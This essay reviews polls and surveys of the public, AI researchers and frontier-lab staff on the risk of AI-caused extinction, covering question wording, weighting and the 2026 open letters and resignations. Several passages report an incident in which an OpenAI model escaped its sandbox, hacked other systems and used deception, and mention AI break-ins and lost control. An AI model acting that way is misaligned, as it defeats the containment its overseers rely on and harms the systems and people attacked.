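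Lists can also distort comparisons between groups. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI, despite the finding that liberals are now more worried than conservatives. Democrats had fewer choices left for AI because 56 percent of them picked climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. The gap on AI is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

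Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, could have inflated the King's College result, in which 41 percent of people in the United Kingdom agreed they were afraid of AI. It could also affect polls on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. In answer to a separate question, 58 percent supported the statement and 22 percent opposed it.

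Both formats invite people to say yes to the same sentence, so the close match between those results doesn't rule out a tendency to agree with whatever is presented. A better check would be to give half of the sample a sentence with the opposite meaning. Pollsters can also offer both sides in one question, so that people choose between them instead of agreeing with a single statement. YouGov (2026) did this in September when it asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect.

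How a pollster describes AI may matter even more. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41 percent expected more harm than good. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found 48 percent and 31 percent. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to call the two equal. Respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, so the results don't show how much each difference mattered.

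### Samples and margins of error

Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, an opt-in panel. It used multilevel regression and poststratification to correct for differences between the panel's members and the population. It fitted a statistical model of how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and used the model to predict the answers of every combination of these groups. It then averaged the predictions, weighting each by that combination's share of the American adult population.

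This works well if the sample has too many young graduates, for example, because the model weights them by their share of the population. It doesn't help if the young graduates who join Prolific think differently about AI from those who don't. To check one likely difference, Rethink Priorities weighted its June results by how often people used the internet, and the estimates barely changed. But the survey still couldn't reach people who are almost never online. Pollsters with probability samples can try to include them. Until June 2024, Pew Research Center gave tablets and data plans to panel members without internet at home, and it now adapts its questions for telephone interviews.

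It is hard to guess whether an online panel would overstate or understate concern about extinction. In 2023, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned than people who never used them, so a panel full of keen internet users might have overstated the concern. But by the summer of 2026, non-users were the most pessimistic about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54 percent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next 10 years, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. If non-users are now more pessimistic about extinction too, an online panel might understate the concern.

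The Annenberg survey is also a convenient example of how weighting affects a margin of error. When some people's answers count for more than others', the result depends more on a few individuals and varies more from one sample to the next. The design effect is the factor by which a survey's variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. The margin grows with its square root:

margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × p(1 − p)/n)

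Annenberg interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and reports a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.7 points if answers were evenly split. Annenberg's margin is larger because the survey had a design effect of 1.67, which multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.67, or about 1.29. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

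YouGov published enough detail about its August 2025 poll to allow a similar calculation. Its weights averaged one and ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent counted almost a hundred times as much as another. A common approximation for the design effect is one plus the variance of such weights, which comes to 1.72 here. For 1,128 respondents, that gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, the same as YouGov reports. As with any opt-in panel, this margin doesn't account for differences between the people who volunteer and everyone else.

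### How easily people change their minds

Rethink Priorities warned in April 2023 that extinction from AI was probably new to most of its respondents, and that pollsters might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. One way to test for this is to give people an argument and see whether their answers change.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which participants turned a dial as they listened to a message to show how they reacted to each part. The first round relied on the executives' warnings, which liberals found more convincing than conservatives did. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), hacked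 others and used deception.

The new message was much more persuasive. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. It was a real example of dangers that had seemed like conjecture to participants in the first round. People in the second round brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other science fiction.

The incident may not explain the whole change, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, including a line acknowledging that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Engagious gives no sample sizes and doesn't say whether the same people took part in both rounds. It was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation. Still, the result fits Jain's view that people respond to a danger once it becomes concrete. It also suggests that warnings alone do little to persuade people who don't already trust the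 executives giving them.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured changes of mind more precisely. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded.

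Eighty-nine people completed both surveys. Sixty-one percent of the audience didn't change their answer, and the mean rose by only 6 points, from about 51 to 57 percent. The median answer shifted more, from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, because the ranges were wide and enough people near the middle moved up one.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their confidence in their answers also rose more than any other group's. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't have more room to rise.

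This audience was not representative of the public. They had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with that title, and 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before the talk began, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Kestin and Soares didn't ask them again later, so the effect might have worn off within days. Even so, if an hour of discussion can change the views of most newcomers, many of the answers pollsters get from people new to the subject are probably tentative too.

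### Whether the polls only record headlines

If opinions are this weakly held, polls on extinction may mostly reflect the week's news. Pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the headlines, as they did in April 2023 and September 2026. Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare and that most surveys capture opinion at a single point in time.

The answers to YouGov's repeated question give this objection some support. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reports that YouGov found 36 percent in late November and early December 2024, a fall too large to be due to chance. YouGov then found that concern rose between March 2025 and a later poll that year. Concern about extinction can evidently fade when the subject leaves the news and later return.

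General unease about AI has been much steadier. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life for every year since 2021. The share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT became widely known, and then stayed between 50 and 52 percent. If the jump had been a reaction to passing headlines, it should have faded by now.

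Rethink Priorities happened to run an even more direct test. Its June 2023 poll began three days after the extinction statement came out, following heavy press coverage. In that poll, 68 percent of people worried at most a little about AI in their daily lives, only slightly fewer than in April. Rethink Priorities calculated that a random person in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a random person in April, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

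These results are all totals, which can stay level even while many individuals change their answers in opposite directions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center can largely rule this out because 1,241 people took both its winter and summer surveys in 2026. It calculated the correlation between their two sets of answers, which would be 1 if they lined up perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI. People's views of AI's effect were therefore about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour, so they clearly weren't answering at random.

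Among the same people, opposition to new data centers in their own area rose by about 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. This fits Jain's account of salience, since opinion moved fastest on something that people could imagine being built nearby.

The objection that answers follow the headlines is therefore weak against polls about AI in general and stronger against polls about extinction. Neither Pew nor Annenberg asked about extinction in these repeated questions. YouGov did, and its results swung by 10 points. But the news can't account for everything. Three months before the September resignation, The Argument had already found that 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely.

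## What AI researchers say about the probability of catastrophe

Many people who answer polls about extinction have barely thought about it, which is a reason to ask specialists. The longest-running survey of specialists' views is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run it four times since 2016.

In 2023, AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal, and wrote to the roughly 20,000 researchers whose contact details it could find. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people responded, about 15 percent of those it contacted. It paid respondents, typically $50, so that people with no special interest in the subject would take part too.

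Nearly all of them answered two questions about disaster. The first was about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a probability for each of five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one. For the second, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the second question.

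| Subject of the question in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence having extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI advances causing an existential catastrophe | 5% |
| AI advances causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing an existential catastrophe | 10% |

AI Impacts deliberately included other outcomes that would effectively end humanity, so none of these medians measures belief in literal extinction alone. It acknowledges that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on everyone dying. Some respondents wrote in other dangers when they had the chance.

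The last row of the table is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and should have had similar views. Perhaps naming a cause made catastrophe seem more likely, as apparently happened in YouGov's polls of the public. The medians also exaggerate the difference, since people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, depending on the question.

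Earlier rounds had much the same results. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, when 352 researchers answered, and the 738 who answered in 2022 gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. In 2022, the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. The forecast moved 13 years earlier with no visible effect on the median risk, which is a little surprising. Some researchers may think the danger doesn't depend on how soon such machines arrive, and others may use 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

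The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the expected dates evidently moved closer again. The 2023 round is still the largest, and most arguments about the survey concern it.

### How a median of 5 percent can go with a mean of 16

For the general question about AI advances causing an existential catastrophe, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Suppose that ten researchers give these answers, in percent:

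0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 70

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 5. The answers add up to 148, so the mean is 14.8. Nearly half of the total comes from the one person who said 70, without whom the mean would be under 9. The real answers were about as spread out. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent.

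Neither the median nor the mean is the single correct summary of researchers' estimates. The median is closer to what a typical researcher thinks, but it would stay the same if the person who said 70 percent had said 100. The mean depends on the size of every answer, so a worried minority can pull it well above what most of the group believes.

Four of the ten invented researchers answered 10 percent or more, so a newspaper could truthfully report that 40 percent of them see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If all four had said 90 percent, that sentence would still be true, but the mean would be almost 38 percent.

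A survey can show that half of researchers think there is at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but not that the chance is 10 percent. That figure could be wrong even if every researcher agreed with it. In 2023, half of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance on the question about losing control, but not on the other questions.

Many researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance were still optimistic overall. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

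### Surveys that find less worry

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent saw more risks.

The team also asked the researchers, who came from more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They answered in their own words, and team members sorted the thousands of replies by hand. Only 3 percent put existential risk first. The team's RAI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

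That conclusion is too strong because the question measures rank. A researcher who thinks catastrophe has a 5 percent chance and more misinformation is nearly certain could easily name misinformation. The result is good evidence that existential risk doesn't dominate researchers' thinking about AI, and is compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent.

AI Impacts criticizes the London survey because only 4 percent of the people invited responded and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, so it isn't neutral, but 4 percent is a low response rate. Tech Brew adds that the London team did its fieldwork before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

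Experts are also more hopeful than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. Experts may understand the benefits better, or people who expect good things from AI may be more likely to make a career of it. Either way, their general optimism is weak evidence that they consider catastrophe unlikely, as the responses of optimists in AI Impacts' survey show.

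### Newer surveys of experts

More recent work mostly covers related questions rather than the probability of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI researchers, policy advisers and other specialists, who answered the same questions over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, they judged that 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic within five years. The list included discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" here must include many harms short of extinction.

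*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that asks computer scientists, economists and people in the technology industry new forecasting questions every month. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives a 23 percent chance that progress by 2030 will be "rapid", with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and developing new cures for cancer, and a 28 percent chance that it will be slow. One reader has argued that this summary misreports the experts' answers. The panel should become more useful as its forecasts come due, because the institute that runs it can then check who was right.

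Researchers also seem to take the idea of an "intelligence explosion" more seriously than they once did. This is a possible route to catastrophe in which AI that improves AI sets off very fast progress. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 percent thought the argument for it was likely to be broadly correct and 50 percent thought it unlikely. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They write that many leading researchers now expect AI to have a bigger impact than every previous technological revolution, because it could automate AI research and speed up its own development. The 25 aren't a representative sample of the field, though, so the interviews are weak evidence of how much opinion has moved.

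*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This policy preference is little indication of how likely they think catastrophe is.

### Domain experts against trained forecasters

AI researchers' knowledge of the technology doesn't make them good at forecasting. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records on questions about politics, economics and other current events. The two groups estimated various dangers and spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put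 it at 0.38 percent. The debate did little to close the gap.

It isn't obvious whether to believe the superforecasters or the specialists. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on questions about 2100. Specialists know more about AI, but people who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to specialize in its risks. In the tournament, well-informed people heard each other's best arguments for months and still disagreed by a factor of eight.

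### Why experts disagree

Individual estimates differ by far more than that. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. He found most of the safety researchers through a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

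Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

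Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted powerful AI sooner than the other cluster did. People in that cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 35 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, and 51 percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

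Much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing a future AI will be. The idea of losing control of AI makes little sense to people who picture a very powerful spreadsheet, while those who picture a new species find it strange to rely on an off switch.

Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Fifty-eight percent were similarly unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

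Researchers who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not having read the safety literature, rather than from disagreeing with it.

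His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and 15 percent of them is only about four people. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reverse. The safety researchers in the sample are an obvious example. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

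Field's own experiment also counts against his explanation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have persuaded some respondents. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people got that far. Kestin and Soares found that an hour of talk and questions did change newcomers' opinions, but those newcomers had chosen to come.

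### Whether worried researchers were more likely to respond

About 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If they were all unconcerned about AI, the true median could be close to zero. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that many researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

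At least a few people declined to take the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher critical of the survey, declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to respond to say why. Only 12 gave an explanation, and two of them cited reasons such as not wanting "long-term" risks to draw attention away from present problems.

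Self-selection can have a large effect. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the AI Impacts survey, and their Harvard audience's mean answer was about 51 percent at the start, compared with 16 percent for the researchers. They changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, but much of the gap presumably comes from who chose to attend.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention extinction, and that 95 percent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few quit over the subject. It adds that 15 percent is a fairly normal response rate for such a long mailing list. These points don't show that the people who ignored the email think like those who answered it.

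AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10 percent said it had been a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of an existential catastrophe was still 5 percent. These respondents had at most discussed the topic a few times, so they are unlikely to have filled in a 15-minute questionnaire out of fear of extinction. This is the survey's best evidence that an influx of worried researchers didn't produce the median.

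Some bias surely remains. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate would have made the result too low. Selective response seems unlikely to have changed the median much, but it could have affected the mean more, because a few extra respondents with very high estimates would be enough to raise it.

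### Whether the probabilities have any basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the deeper objection that even a perfect sample of researchers would yield only guesses. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the chance of some asteroid impacts from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophe. They argue that forecasters are therefore left with personal judgment, and that expressing it as a number makes it look more rigorous than it is.

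A probability of this kind is subjective, meaning that it expresses how strongly a person believes something. A researcher who says 5 percent considers catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of 20. A series of subjective probabilities can still be checked against what happens. If a weather forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of rain on a thousand days and it rains on about 50 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction could happen only once and no one would survive to compare it with the forecast.

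There is plenty of evidence that the estimates are unreliable. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. Although these milestones sound nearly the same, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median estimates were more than 69 years apart.

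Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect for extinction. According to AI Impacts, they gave one group examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than the usual answers. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result and that a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would naturally enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. The second point seems right about the researchers who entered 5 or more, but it assumes they had a definite probability in mind before they were asked.

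People can also come to trust an estimate just because it is often repeated. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 large language models from 33 developers, and they typically answered about 10 percent. He warns that these aren't independent judgments, because the models' training text probably included the expert surveys. People who work in AI read about those surveys too, so they may agree partly because they have seen the same figure.

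AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough, but argues that the survey still shows that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk, whether or not 5 percent is the right number. People used to say that nobody in the field was worried, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Grace also argues that governments have to guess how large the danger is, since rushing a technology assumes that it is small and regulating strictly assumes that it is large enough to justify the restrictions. She would rather have the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

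The first argument succeeds. The second shows that someone has to judge the risk, but not that averaging the judgments of people who build AI systems produces a reliable estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't set policy as if it knew the chance was 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 20. But the lack of a reliable estimate also gives a government no grounds to assume there is no risk.

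Another critic, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague ideas draw attention away from urgent existing problems. His complaint about vagueness is fair, since researchers may have different catastrophes in mind, and a policy that would prevent one might not prevent another.

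Some decisions require only a rough judgment of whether a risk exceeds what the decision-maker will accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security professionals for such a judgment. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, its report, found that 61 percent thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above the highest level they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI. They answered before a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026 in which developers lost control of frontier models.

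## What AI company staff and executives say about the danger

Nobody seems to have published a systematic survey of staff at frontier AI companies, and surveys of published AI researchers don't report separately on the people who build frontier models. Nearly everything outsiders know about insiders' views comes from open letters, resignations, interviews, testimony and company filings. These are good evidence of what particular people were willing to say, but much weaker evidence of how many colleagues agree.

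### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint that the company had put product launches ahead of safety. The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

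Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before then is weak evidence of what they thought. Some may have had no worries about safety, and others may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The dangers they listed ran from worsening inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public.

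The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough because those focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks aren't yet regulated.

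The letter contains none of the non-public information it mentions, so readers can't judge how alarming that information is, and some of it might be reassuring. The letter is therefore good evidence that the companies know relevant things that outsiders don't, but not that they are hiding proof of a particular danger.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of the 13 were working at an AI company at the time, and only one of those, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees, said he had "lost hope" that OpenAI would act responsibly (Verma and Tiku, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks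 of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, far more insiders signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which came out on 28 July 2026. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. By September there were roughly 1,400.

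Signing had also become much safer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees who signed it were agreeing with their bosses, while the anonymous signatories of 2024 were criticizing theirs. So growing fear can't account for all of the increase from one named employee to hundreds.

The signatories wrote that there was "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produced. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these are tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't call for a slowdown now or mention extinction.

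An open letter from employees of frontier AI labs begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He called the opening "one way of phrasing" a dispute over whether AI has a 2–20 percent or a 90 percent chance of destroying civilization, and added that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it immediately. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter's vagueness was deliberate and sensible because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

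People with different views on slowing AI signed the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while his colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. A signature is evidence that someone wants the option to slow down, so the 1,400 signatories shouldn't all be counted as people who expect AI to kill everyone.

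### The resignations of autumn 2026

Coxon was much more explicit when he resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted their rivals even less.

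His most widely repeated claim was that AI developers sincerely think AI might kill everyone before 2030. He told Wired that the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt him to speak out. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he also told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested.

After a fairly junior researcher resigned from Anthropic, former colleagues agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent in the next ten years, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger considered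 the risk from current models low. He was worried about the superintelligence that might result once AI systems help to build their successors.

Nolan points out that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10 percent that AI Impacts found when it asked researchers about losing control of AI. But Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because he set a ten-year deadline and counted only the death of all humans.

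Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only methods that "nudge" it towards better behaviour, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Zeteo collected statements from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, Hubinger, and current staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation that week. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

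The prominent people who rejected the warning that week were mostly outsiders. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop" and said that the free market, industry collaboration and work with government could reduce the harms. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits described the recent break-ins by AI models as mostly security incidents, which better security practices could help prevent. He declined to predict the future, so he wasn't really contradicting Hubinger, whose estimate is about systems that don't exist yet.

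Anthropic did not dispute Hubinger's number in its public reply. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been transparent that AI would bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks. The spokesperson also said Anthropic was building models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, so he knew unusually well how the company decides that a model is ready. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his main argument that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems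 and then improves its safeguards, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants require. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's criticism is easier to check than Coxon's, because no inspector could establish whether the chance of extinction is above 10 percent. To check Robinson's, an outside inspector could examine how OpenAI tests a model before launch, how long it allows for testing and what it does when a test goes badly.

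### The executives' estimates

Few chief executives have given a number, and the ones who have weren't all estimating the same thing.

| Executive | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% "p(doom)" | Reported in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | Reported in September 2026 |
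| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No published figure found | – |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No published figure found | – |

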